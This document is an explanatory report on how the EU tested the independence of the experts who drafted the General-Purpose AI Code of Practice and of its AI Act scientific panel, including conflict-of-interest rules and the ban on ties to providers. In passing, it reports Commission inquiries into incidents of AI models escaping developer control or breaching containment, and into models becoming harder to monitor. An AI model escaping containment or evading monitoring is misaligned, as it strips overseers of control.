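# Expertise and independence in the appointment of EU AI expert advisers

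## The EU's AI expert advisers and where such experts work

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this part through its AI Office.

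The Commission relies on outside experts for much of the technical judgement involved. Thirteen of them drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the code), which was published in July 2025 and gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Since June 2026, a scientific panel of 60 experts has advised the AI Office on enforcement. For both jobs, the Commission wanted people who understand the most advanced models and are independent of the companies that make them. Few people meet both requirements, because companies make nearly all of those models and disclose less about them than they used to.

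### What the AI Act asks of companies

The duties fall on providers. A provider is any person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* reproduces beside the rules on the panel, covers public authorities as well as companies.

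The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024), which opened the drafting of the code, summarises the obligations of providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation and hand it to the AI Office on request, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training material. Providers that release a model free and open-source are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

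Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. Roughly, this is the risk that a very capable or widely used model will cause widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

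All this began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce the duties for new models only from August 2026, and can do so for models already on the market only from August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, found the supervision before that date "very cooperative".

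### The chairs who drafted the code

The Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how many tests are enough, who should run them, or what result should stop a release. It leaves these details to a code of practice and makes the AI Office responsible for having one written. In 2024 the office invited providers, other firms, civil society organisations, copyright holders and academics to join a plenary with four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the assessment of systemic risks, measures to mitigate them, and companies' internal risk governance.

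Each group had a chair and vice-chairs, all referred to here as "the chairs". Academics and other independent experts could volunteer, and the AI Office chose among them based on expertise, ability to do the job and independence. The Commission introduced the chairs on 30 September 2024, in a notice that IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted.

The European AI Office described the chairs' role modestly, as synthesising participants' submissions, moderating discussions and helping with the drafting. In practice, the chairs wrote the text. They prepared the first draft (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), and the Commission credits the final version of 10 July 2025 to "13 independent experts". More than 1,000 stakeholders gave input, and when that many people disagree about a sentence, whoever writes the next draft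 has a good deal of freedom in settling it.

The chairs could not put their text into force. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, had to judge whether it was adequate, and the Commission could have issued common rules if they had found it inadequate. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that signs and follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance, with less administrative work and more legal certainty than a provider that takes another route. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A tie to a company would have mattered most in this chapter, because the wording of a single sentence could spare one of those providers a lot of testing or impose strict requirements that fall mainly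 on its rivals.

The chairs' work ended with the code. The next group of experts has a longer term and deals with particular companies.

### The powers of the scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act created the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. According to the Commission's page about the panel, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and most of them work at universities.

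Much of the panel's work is advisory. Members help the AI Office decide whether a model has systemic risk, develop tests and benchmarks, and write templates. National authorities can ask for their help too, and the Commission may appoint a member to evaluate a model on its behalf. The panel also has two formal powers.

The first is the qualified alert, a warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but they need a simple majority of the panel to send it, which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The AI Office can ask for more information, and once the alert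 is complete, it has two weeks to act or close the matter. If the Office acts, the Commission can demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model and request measures. It can also designate the model as having systemic risk, which brings heavier duties.

The panel can also ask for information that a provider has not published. The threshold for this is lower. A rapporteur, the member whom the Commission has put in charge of a task, makes the request, and at least a third of the panel (20 of 60 members) must support it. The rapporteur has to show that the task cannot go ahead without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office weighs the request against the protection of trade secrets, again within two weeks. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the provider. Only the rapporteur and the members who contribute to the task can see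 the information, and only for a limited time.

In both procedures, the panel can start the process, but the AI Office decides. A single member's independence matters little in votes, since one member with a tie to a provider could rarely block an alert that 31 others want. It matters more when that member is a rapporteur, who chooses what to ask for, reads confidential documents that may belong to a competitor of a former employer, and drafts the advice that the other members see. The Commission must take possible conflicts of interest into account when it assigns these roles, which is hard to do without knowing what the conflicts are.

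The panel also has influence outside these procedures. On 9 October 2026 the Commission called a special meeting about incidents in which models had escaped their developers' control, how far people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve AI systems. Since then, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members have contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission describes these as the AI Office's own requests, so the panel seems to have helped shape an inquiry into two of the largest providers without using either of its formal powers. Members do not need to reach a voting threshold to contribute in this way.

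### Interests, conflicts, independence and impartiality

An interest is any job, contract, grant, shareholding, position or family tie that bears on the subject of the advice. Nearly everyone who knows a field well has some. A conflict of interest is narrower. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) defines it as a situation in which an interest may compromise a person's capacity to advise independently and in the public interest, or in which others may reasonably perceive that it does. The second part makes the definition demanding, because even an unbiased expert has a conflict of interest if others may reasonably doubt their capacity to advise in this way.

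Applicants must declare their interests, but the European Commission tells them that declaring one does not disqualify them. Its officials decide whether each interest creates a conflict, and if it does, they may refuse the applicant or appoint the person with restrictions. Whether there is a conflict depends on the work. For example, a professor whose laboratory received free computing time from Google three years ago would have to declare it. That interest would matter little for work on a template for reporting computing power, but a good deal more for an alert about one of Google's models.

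Some critics reject the idea that conflicts of interest can be handled case by case. In September 2024, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, wrote to the Commission about the panel. The letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) by Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan, quotes David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government, who says that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and that the only remedy is to eliminate it. The EU's legislators had already chosen a middle course in the AI Act, which requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts but also bars people with one kind of tie from membership.

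Article 68(2) of the AI Act requires experts to be independent from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, which the Commission's regulation spells out as a ban on certain jobs and contracts. Article 68(4) adds a separate, wider duty of impartiality. Experts must do their work "with impartiality and objectivity" and must neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. An expert's bias could come from a government, a donor, a political cause, or a published opinion that would be embarrassing to retract.

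A person can be independent or impartial without being both. An engineer at a provider may be able to judge the company's own model impartially but still fails the test of independence. A researcher at a grant-funded safety group may never have received money from a provider and so passes that test, but people can still dispute the researcher's impartiality. Independence has the practical advantage that an official can check much of it against a CV, while assessing impartiality requires a judgement about the person.

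Official and explanatory texts do not always distinguish independence from related terms. In the declaration of interests, experts must list whatever might compromise their "independence, impartiality and objectivity", and the overview at artificialintelligenceact.eu explains independence as having no conflicts of interest with providers. On this reading, independence is a matter of degree, and a shareholding or an old grant might count against it. The Act's own rule is narrower. It concerns ties to providers, which makes where AI experts work directly relevant.

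### Where the experts work

Companies build almost all of the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6 per cent), companies and universities jointly produced five, other organisations produced two, and academia produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. Geography adds to the difficulty for a European regulator, because 50 of the models came from the United States, 30 from China and two from Europe.

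Universities helped build six of the 95 models, five of them with a company. An academic who helped build a notable model in 2025 therefore very probably worked with company staff, which is the kind of relationship that a declaration of interests reveals.

The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. More importantly, the figures count models rather than experts. The panel needs people who can build models, but also people who can test them, who understand computer security, or who know enough biology to tell whether a model's answer would help somebody make a weapon. Much of the expertise in testing, security and biology exists outside the providers. The 91.6 per cent figure measures who has recent experience of making a leading model, and companies do have a near-monopoly on that kind of expertise.

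Computing power helps explain why. The AI Index puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, and reports that capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. Large cloud companies are driving this growth. Among notable models, those from industry used the most computing power for training. Academics can read about training runs of that size, and perhaps study the finished models, but they will seldom get to run one themselves.

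In 2022, 77 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry. By 2024 that share had fallen to 62.75 per cent, with 31.59 per cent going into academia, according to *AI in Academia* (2026), a blog post that draws on the same AI Index. The total number of new PhDs rose by 22 per cent over those two years, so the number going into industry stayed about the same, and academia took all of the growth. For every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and 62.75 per cent of 122 is about 77. Stanford HAI writes that the "share" going to industry stayed flat, but the percentages show that only the number did.

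This is mildly good news for the Commission, though it will take time to matter. The figures cover only North America, while at least four-fifths of the panel must be nationals of EU countries or of the three other countries in the European Economic Area. New PhDs are also not yet the kind of experts the Commission asked for, since applicants had to show professional experience and "proven scientific impact". The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, which may also help Europe somewhat, although some of those who stay away will join companies elsewhere.

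A university post does not guarantee independence either, because companies also fund university research. The best-known study of this is *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), which compares large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's earlier use of research money to influence science and public debate. ICCL argued in the letter to the Commission that providers had "invested heavily" in capturing academia as an indirect way to influence regulators, citing this study and a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* investigation into Google's payments to professors.

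Both pieces of evidence predate ChatGPT, and several of today's most important providers were small or did not exist when the newspaper did its reporting. The more recent support in ICCL's letter consists of opinions. Jonathan Kanter, then the US government's chief antitrust lawyer, said in September 2024 that it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert", and ICCL reports that a former chief economist of the Commission made the same point that month. Kanter was speaking about a range of fields. Neither comment measures how many AI researchers at European universities have company funding, and ICCL gave no figure. The worry is reasonable, but the extent of the problem in 2026 is uncertain.

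ICCL's letter also contains the most direct denial that a shortage exists. Shrishak and Ryan assured the Commission that it "will not find it difficult" to set up an excellent and impartial panel, because the EU and its member states already fund the best academics in their fields. This fits poorly with the quotation from Kanter one paragraph earlier, because if neutral academics have become rare, the Commission should expect to have trouble finding 60 of them. A publicly funded laboratory can also easily have company funding. ICCL did allow for the chance that it was wrong, suggesting in a footnote that experts with conflicts could sit on the Advisory Forum, a separate body in which industry has seats, instead of the panel.

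### What outsiders cannot easily learn

How much the absence of company staff from a panel matters depends on what only those staff know. In 2025, developers most often released notable models through an interface that lets outside programmers send queries, and next most often by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. Independent researchers can test such models thoroughly, and many do, which narrows the gap between what they and company staff know about models on the market.

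They can learn much less about how a company made the model. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models. Stanford HAI points out that this limits outside researchers' ability to check safety claims. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index.

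Models that a company has not released are even harder to study, since only the developer and perhaps some chosen partners can use them. The law does little to help, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they are put on the market, as the European AI Office explained in 2024. Outsiders who judge the field by the models on sale therefore see somewhat older technology than company researchers work with every day.

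In the autumn of 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for all instances in which their models had breached containment, meaning the technical limits that should keep a model inside its test environment. It also asked whether any of these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites a report by the news outlet *Rapporteur* that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The regulator had to write to the companies to get these basic safety facts, while some of their employees would already have known part of the answer.

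The AI Office has the legal power to demand documents, but that power works best for people who already know what to look for, so the Office can still benefit from insiders. The panel's rapporteur must justify the scope of a request in advance, and it is difficult to justify asking for a log or an internal test without knowing whether it exists. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made the related point that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

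The value of insiders has limits. Someone who works at Anthropic knows how Anthropic trains its models but may know little more than an informed outsider about how Google trains its own. Secrecy agreements can keep insiders from telling the Commission the most useful things, and a former employee's knowledge quickly goes out of date because the field moves so fast. Their more lasting advantage is probably a general sense of how development works in a large laboratory, what usually goes wrong there, and which of a company's answers need further questioning.

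Many of the people who best know how the most advanced models are developed and how they fail have ties to providers. The Commission loses their expertise if it excludes everyone with such ties, but admitting them gives companies a voice in rules and investigations that concern their own products, and gives the public less reason to trust the advice.

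## How independence was tested for the chairs of the general-purpose AI code

The AI Office first faced this trade-off in the summer of 2024 and had to decide quickly. It took applications for the code from 30 July to 25 August, and the Commission introduced the chairs five weeks after applications closed. The same step took eight and a half months for the scientific panel.

### What the call required

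The European AI Office did not require candidates for chair to live or work in the EU. Its call for candidates provides for no outside jury and no appeal against the Office's choice.

Applicants had to know the subject of at least one working group, which they could show with publications, degrees, research projects, professional experience or awards. They also had to show that they could run the process, for instance through experience moderating large discussions. The work was unpaid and weekly, with some intensive periods, from September 2024 to April 2025.

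Applicants had to have "no financial interest or other interest" that could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity. They also had to commit to acting independently and in the public interest. Their applications had to include a CV and a declaration of any direct or indirect interests related to the drafting of the code.

Read literally, this is a strict test. Any interest that could affect the person's judgement counts, even if it is not financial and does not involve an AI provider. A grant from a foundation that campaigns for tighter regulation could disqualify an applicant as easily as shares in Google.

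The call sets no minimum value for a holding to count, although many people own a little of Microsoft through a pension fund. It also sets no cut-off date for old jobs and grants, and it gives no examples. Officials must have set such limits when they read the applications, but applicants could not know in advance what they would be.

It is also unclear whether independence was a condition every chair had to meet or a factor officials could weigh against a candidate's other strengths. The word "must" suggests a condition. But independence appears in a list of criteria for the AI Office to consider, and according to IEU Monitoring's copy of the Commission's notice of 30 September 2024, the selection "prioritised" expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance.

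### The argument for merit

In August 2024, before the AI Office announced its choice of chairs, Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer explained in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* how they thought it should choose. Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), and had worked on the AI Act negotiations. Kutterer was managing director of Considerati, a consultancy.

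They expected the chairs to have a lot of influence as "de facto pen holders", so they wanted the AI Office to select them on merit. By merit they meant strong technical, socio-technical or governance expertise on general-purpose models, and experience running committees at European or international level. The code had to be ambitious about systemic risk and still technically feasible, and they thought chairs with these skills could achieve both.

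Zenner and Kutterer based their argument for independence on the EU's first Code of Practice on Disinformation, from 2018, which had left many auditors with the impression that companies were committing to the minimum. After a stern review, the Commission pushed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and pressed participants to accept an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer concluded that the independence criteria would be "crucial for safeguarding the credibility and proper balance" of the new drafting process. They still expected AI companies to dominate it, because the companies had extra workshops with the chairs and did not have to sign the result.

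Zenner and Kutterer wanted both merit and independence, but they gave no rule for a candidate who has both expertise and a tie to a provider. People in this field can hold a mix of positions. Kutterer, for example, ran the consultancy, advised SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and did research at a French university. To apply the call's test to a CV like that, an official would have to ask who the consultancy's clients were and whether the non-profit had a stake in the code.

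The two writers also pointed out that many leading AI safety experts are based outside the EU. They wanted strong EU representation among the chairs, but thought internationally known experts would make the code more legitimate and easier for non-EU companies to go along with.

The AI Office's choices fit this advice. Ten of the 13 chairs were EU nationals, just short of the panel's later four-fifths quota. But according to the Commission's notice, seven of the 13 worked at universities in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Of the nine chairs who led the three groups on systemic risk, only two, Matthias Samwald in Vienna and Daniel Privitera in Berlin, had a post at an organisation in the EU. This supports the claim that safety expertise is concentrated outside the EU, though it may partly reflect who applied. Zenner was satisfied with the vice-chairs at least, and in Tech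 Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* he credited their hands-on expertise with much of the code's adoption.

### Who passed the test

The AI Office did not treat a past job at a major provider as disqualifying. Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on simulations for training several AI agents together. He later helped to build the technical research team of the UK government's AI Safety Institute and its team for evaluating autonomous systems. By September 2024 he was an independent systems designer. The call set no cooling-off period, and the Commission's notice does not give the date he left DeepMind. The panel's later ban covers only current employment and contracts, so it would not have excluded him for that job either.

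Privitera, a vice-chair of the group on technical risk mitigation, had founded and still ran the KIRA Center, a non-profit that works on AI policy. Such an organisation has no product to sell, but it has a professional interest in what AI rules contain, and the call's term "other interest" is broad enough to cover that. The AI Office either did not regard his post there as such an interest or judged that it could not affect his independence.

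Nuria Oliver, who co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright, sat on the board of Spain's AI supervisory agency. Few people would object to a tie with a public regulator, but whether it counted as an "other interest" was again left to officials' judgement.

Privitera was also lead writer of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, led by Yoshua Bengio, who chaired Privitera's working group. Overlaps like this lend some support to the charge that several chairs were too close to the school of thought most worried about catastrophe from AI. The reply is that 75 experts wrote that report with the backing of 30 countries, that the AI Act itself requires providers to address systemic risks, and that the chairs also included copyright scholars, a former MEP and a researcher who had worked on algorithmic bias.

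### What "absence of financial interests" covered

The best-known description of the test comes from the chairs. In the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues wrote that the AI Office had selected them for their expertise, experience and "independence (including absence of financial interests)". The European AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) repeats the phrase.

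Unlike the call, this wording leaves out "other interest" and does not specify that the interest must be one that could affect the person's independence. Without that qualification, it cannot be literally true. The chairs worked unpaid for more than nine months, so they must have lived on something else, in most cases presumably a salary or stipend from a university or non-profit. The phrase is best read as shorthand for the call's test, meaning that the chairs had no financial interest that the AI Office thought could affect their work on the code.

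Even so, it is unclear what that covered. Shares in a provider are the clearest case, since their value could depend on how strict the code was, though the AI Office published no minimum holding. An applicant receiving a salary from a provider would also have failed the test. Zacherl's appointment shows that a past salary did not necessarily disqualify an applicant. But a former employee of a technology company may keep shares or options after leaving, and the call did not specify whether an applicant had to sell them.

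Research grants are the most uncertain case, and probably the most important one for academics. A professor who funds doctoral students with a grant from Google has no personal stake in the company but has good reason not to displease it. The call required applicants to declare "indirect" interests, so a careful applicant would have listed the grant. It is unclear whether the AI Office would then have rejected the application.

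The chairs' statement is reasonable evidence that the AI Office asked about their finances and found nothing it considered disqualifying. It is weaker evidence that the chairs had no ties worth knowing about, because they were describing their own selection and did not define the term.

### Publication, and the comparison with the panel

Readers could have answered some of these questions from the declarations, but the call said only that the AI Office "might" publish the declarations and CVs of the people it appointed. The Commission introduced the chairs with short biographies, which list posts and honours but no shareholdings or research funders. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its main web page on the drafting, linked to those biographies in March 2025 but not to any declarations. It is unclear whether the AI Office published them elsewhere.

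A week before the drafting began, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*, for the news service MLex, that three MEPs were questioning how the Commission was appointing the chairs. On 5 December 2024 two MEPs, Svenja Hahn and Zenner's employer Axel Voss, signed a written question about the appointments. The tracking site Parltrack lists it in *3 Written questions of Svenja HAHN* and *6 Written questions of Axel VOSS*.

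A year later a researcher used the EU's freedom-of-information rules to ask for the slides on applications and selection shown to participants at the start of the process. The researcher also asked for lists of participants, feedback on the drafts and papers on the tasks of two consultancies that supported the drafting, but not for the chairs' declarations. The Commission took until February 2026 to propose cutting the request to 15 documents, and later sent files in several batches. The correspondence is on AsktheEU, a website for such requests.

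The panel's rules give the AI Office less discretion than it had with the chairs. Article 68 of the AI Act requires the panel's members to be independent and obliges the Commission to publish their declarations. Article 56, on codes of practice, allows independent experts to support the drafting but does not mention chairs. The AI Office created the post of chair in its call, wrote the independence test and decided which candidates met it.

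The two sets of rules also differ on what happens after appointment. As a condition of membership, panel members must stay free of jobs and contracts with providers for their whole term. The chairs had to declare their interests when they applied, but the call did not require them to report new ones. It also set no penalty for an incomplete declaration and no procedure for recusal. The AI Office could presumably have asked a chair to step down, but it had not committed to doing so.

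The chairs' test was wider than the panel's ban because it applied to any interest that could affect a person's judgement. In principle, the AI Office could have rejected a chair for a tie that would not automatically exclude a panel member. However, outsiders can check the panel's ban against published declarations, and they had no comparable way to check the chairs' test.

Secrecy about interests probably did less harm here than it would on the panel, because much of the chairs' work was open to inspection. The AI Office published each draft, collected hundreds of comments, and promised to give all participants minutes of the chairs' workshops with providers. If a chair had weakened a commitment to help one company, that company's rivals and critics would have seen the new wording and could have objected. But they could not have known the chair's motive, and the chair could have given a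 respectable reason for the change. Far fewer people can observe the work of a panel rapporteur who reads a provider's confidential documents.

### The later code on AI-generated content

In September 2025 the AI Office began recruiting for another code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content such as deepfakes. The European Commission's announcement, *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025), again leaves the appointment of chairs and vice-chairs to the AI Office. In it, the Commission promises to involve independent experts but does not define independence or mention financial interests. The terms of the call are in a separate document.

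Applications closed on 9 October, and the Commission presented the chairs on 5 November, an even shorter interval than in 2024. *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the group on technical labelling got chairs with a technology background, and the group on deepfakes got experts in media studies and law.

A more varied group of companies has money at stake in this code. The AI Office invited both providers of generative AI systems and firms that supply the techniques for marking content to take part. An academic who had founded a watermarking company might have no job or contract with any AI provider and still profit if the code favoured that company's method. The broad wording of 2024 would cover this interest, but a ban like the panel's could miss it.

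## The ban on employment and contracts with AI providers

For the scientific panel, the Commission replaced the open-ended test it had used for the chairs with a rule that bars anyone who has a job at an AI provider or a contract with one. Officials weigh every other interest case by case, so these are the only ties whose consequence an applicant should be able to look up in advance. That is difficult in practice because the Commission changed the wording twice in eight months, and the version in its call for applications, read literally, would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT.

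### The wording of the Act and the regulation

The ban stems from Article 68(2)(b) of the AI Act, which requires experts to "be able to demonstrate" their "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models" (text from the Future of Life Institute's website). This puts the burden of proof on the applicant. The article does not define independence, and it leaves the Commission to set up the panel by regulation.

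The European Commission set a more concrete test in Article 10(2) of its March 2025 regulation. During the two-year term, an expert may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider". The sentence ends with the qualifier "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

The placement of the qualifier makes it unclear whether it applies only to contracts or also to employment. On the first reading, every employee is excluded, but an expert may keep a harmless contract. On the second, an employee can also argue that the job is harmless. An engineer at OpenAI would lose that argument, but a doctor at a hospital that has built its own diagnostic software might win it. Employment is itself a contract, so the drafters had little reason to name it separately unless they wanted to treat it more strictly. This favours excluding every employee,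 but only slightly, because lawyers often list things that overlap.

It is also unclear whether a person with no job or contract with a provider automatically counts as independent, but the ban is better read as a minimum requirement. If Article 10(2) were a complete definition of independence, a founder who owns most of a start-up but has no salary from it or contract with it would pass, which can hardly be the correct reading of the Act. Article 3 of the regulation separately lists independence under Article 68(2)(b) of the Act as a selection criterion, so the Commission could refuse the founder on that ground.

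If a member breaches the ban, for example by taking a job at a provider halfway through the term, the Commission "may" dismiss that person and appoint someone from the reserve list of qualified applicants, but removal is not automatic. The AI Office may also take other "appropriate measures", so it could in principle choose a milder response.

### The stricter wording of the call

When the European Commission invited applications in June 2025, it repeated the ban without the qualifier. A candidate could not be "an employee of, or in a contractual relationship with" a provider, whether or not the tie could affect the candidate's judgement. The Commission also moved the start of the ban from the beginning of the term to the day of application.

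The earlier date mattered most to company employees. The regulation alone would have let a researcher at Google DeepMind apply while still working there and resign on being appointed. The call required the researcher to resign before applying, more than eight months before the Commission announced the members. Members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office requests and they carry out as rapporteur or contributor. Few people would probably give up a salary for a chance at occasional paid work unless they were leaving anyway.

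As worded in the call, the ban applies at the time of application and during the term of office, but not in the months between. Somebody could therefore have applied from a university in September, worked for a provider over the winter and left before the appointment. Officials should at least have learned of such a job, because candidates had to update their declarations before being appointed.

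A call for applications cannot amend a regulation, but this regulation has the Commission appoint experts on the basis of criteria in the call, which gives the Commission some room to add requirements. Officials could therefore reject an applicant over a harmless contract, yet they would struggle to dismiss a sitting member over the same contract, because the grounds for dismissal refer back to Article 10, which includes the qualifier. Whoever drafted the call may have dropped the qualifier simply to shorten a clumsy sentence, but the rule is unworkable without it.

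### What the October 2024 draft would have excluded

The European Commission's initial proposal, the *Draft implementing regulation* (2024), published on 18 October of that year, was much stricter. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes the two relevant provisions. Draft Article 10(2) barred experts from having "financial or other interests in a provider", and draft Article 3 made "absence of conflict of interest" a selection criterion.

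Article 10(2) of the draft would have excluded a professor for owning a single Microsoft share. The selection criterion was broader and also covered people with no ties to a provider. For example, a lawyer whose clients are music publishers in dispute with AI companies has a conflict of interest when advising on how providers should treat copyright, even without an interest in any provider.

The Commission dropped both provisions. Under the final text, the professor may keep the share, subject to the rules on declaring it. The ban does not exclude the lawyer, so officials decide whether the clients are a problem. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal news report, similarly describes the requirement as narrowing from having no conflicts of interest to being independent of providers. It adds that the final text does not expressly treat work for right holders or think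 tanks as compromising, and the wording that ICCL quotes supports this. But LexisNexis describes the final ban as covering only providers of general-purpose models, when it covers providers of any AI system, a far larger group.

ICCL also pointed out a contradiction in the draft, which required every member to be free of conflicts but also required officials to consider "possible conflicts of interests" when choosing rapporteurs. ICCL wanted the Commission to keep the strict criterion and amend the passage about rapporteurs. The Commission instead changed the criterion and kept the passage. Under the final regulation, officials still consider conflicts when they assign tasks, and the panel's secretariat is responsible for managing those conflicts.

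The consultation ran until 15 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. ICCL asked for the toughest rule, under which candidates would be ineligible if they declared any conflict. The Future of Life Institute, in its *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024), proposed no change to the ban itself but asked the Commission to publish declarations within two weeks. It also wanted to leave room for experts from outside Europe because, it said, advanced expertise on AI risks is "generally scarce globally".

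Other respondents cared more about what the experts would know. The actuaries' association AAE (2024) supported a broad range of expertise and wanted the panel to look beyond general-purpose models. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of a professional society for computing, warned in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) that the limit of three experts per country could exclude specialists available only in certain regions.

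ACT | The App Association, which represents small app developers, asked in its *Feedback of ACT* (2024) for the panel to include experts from "all market sectors and levels", particularly small firms. The ban makes this difficult because a small firm that sells an app with its own AI system inside is a provider, so its staff cannot join. The Commission could meet the request only by appointing people who used to work at such firms, or who work at firms that use AI without supplying it.

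None of these five organisations asked for the narrower ban. The technology industry association CCIA Europe (2024) also responded to the consultation. The recitals of the final regulation, where the Commission sets out its reasons, do not explain the change. One likely reason is that a ban on any financial interest would have covered small holdings in pension funds, and the Commission would have had to reject applicants who had them or make an exception. The final wording is also closer to the Act, which requires members to be independent from providers but not free of every conflict of interest.

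### Who counts as a provider

The ban covers many more providers than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies people usually have in mind when they discuss it. Springlex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity*, an annotated copy of the regulation, inserts the Act's definition of a provider into the text of the ban. Under that definition, the ban includes public authorities and anyone else who puts an AI system into service under their own name, even free of charge.

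A provider can therefore be a hospital that builds software to read its own scans, a tax office with its own fraud-detection system, a three-person start-up, or a university that runs a chatbot it built for students. None of them has much to gain from the panel's advice on the largest models. The ban as worded in the call would still cover their employees, who would have to rely on the regulation's qualifier.

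Article 2(8) of the Act, which ETO reproduces in its collection of AI laws, excludes research and testing before release, so a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in-house for research is not yet a provider. The Act's definitions also tie supply on the market to commercial activity, so a university that puts a model online for other researchers may not be a provider either. This is less certain once a company builds a product on the model or the university earns licence fees from it.

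A well-funded company that is training its first large model and has released nothing is also not literally a provider. Article 10(2) does not mention its employees, although they have as much at stake in how the AI Office classifies models as anyone at Google. Officials could still reject such an applicant for lack of impartiality, but they would have to make that judgement themselves.

The Commission cannot have applied the widest reading consistently. Most of the 60 members work at universities, and at least one of those universities has very likely put an AI system into service under its own name. Presumably officials asked whether the employer was a provider whose interests the panel's work could affect, which is a sensible question and one the regulation's qualifier permits.

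### How the rule applies to particular ties

The table shows the outcome for six common ties under the regulation and under a literal reading of the call. "Declare" means the expert may join if officials find no disqualifying conflict after reading the declaration of interests.

| Tie | Regulation | Call, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Employee on leave from a provider | Barred | Barred |
| Former employee who left last month and still holds shares | Not barred; declare | Not barred if the person left before applying; declare |
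| Professor whose university takes a company grant | Not barred; declare | Not barred; declare |
| Professor whose university publishes an open model | Uncertain, probably not barred | Barred if the university counts as a provider |
| Researcher with free computing credits | Uncertain; declare | Barred if the researcher personally agreed to the provider's terms |
| Paying chatbot user | Ignored | Barred |

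The ban normally still applies to someone on leave from an AI provider, because leave suspends the work but not the employment contract. Someone who plans to return also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The ban applies to a professor who works one day a week at a provider too, because it sets no minimum number of hours.

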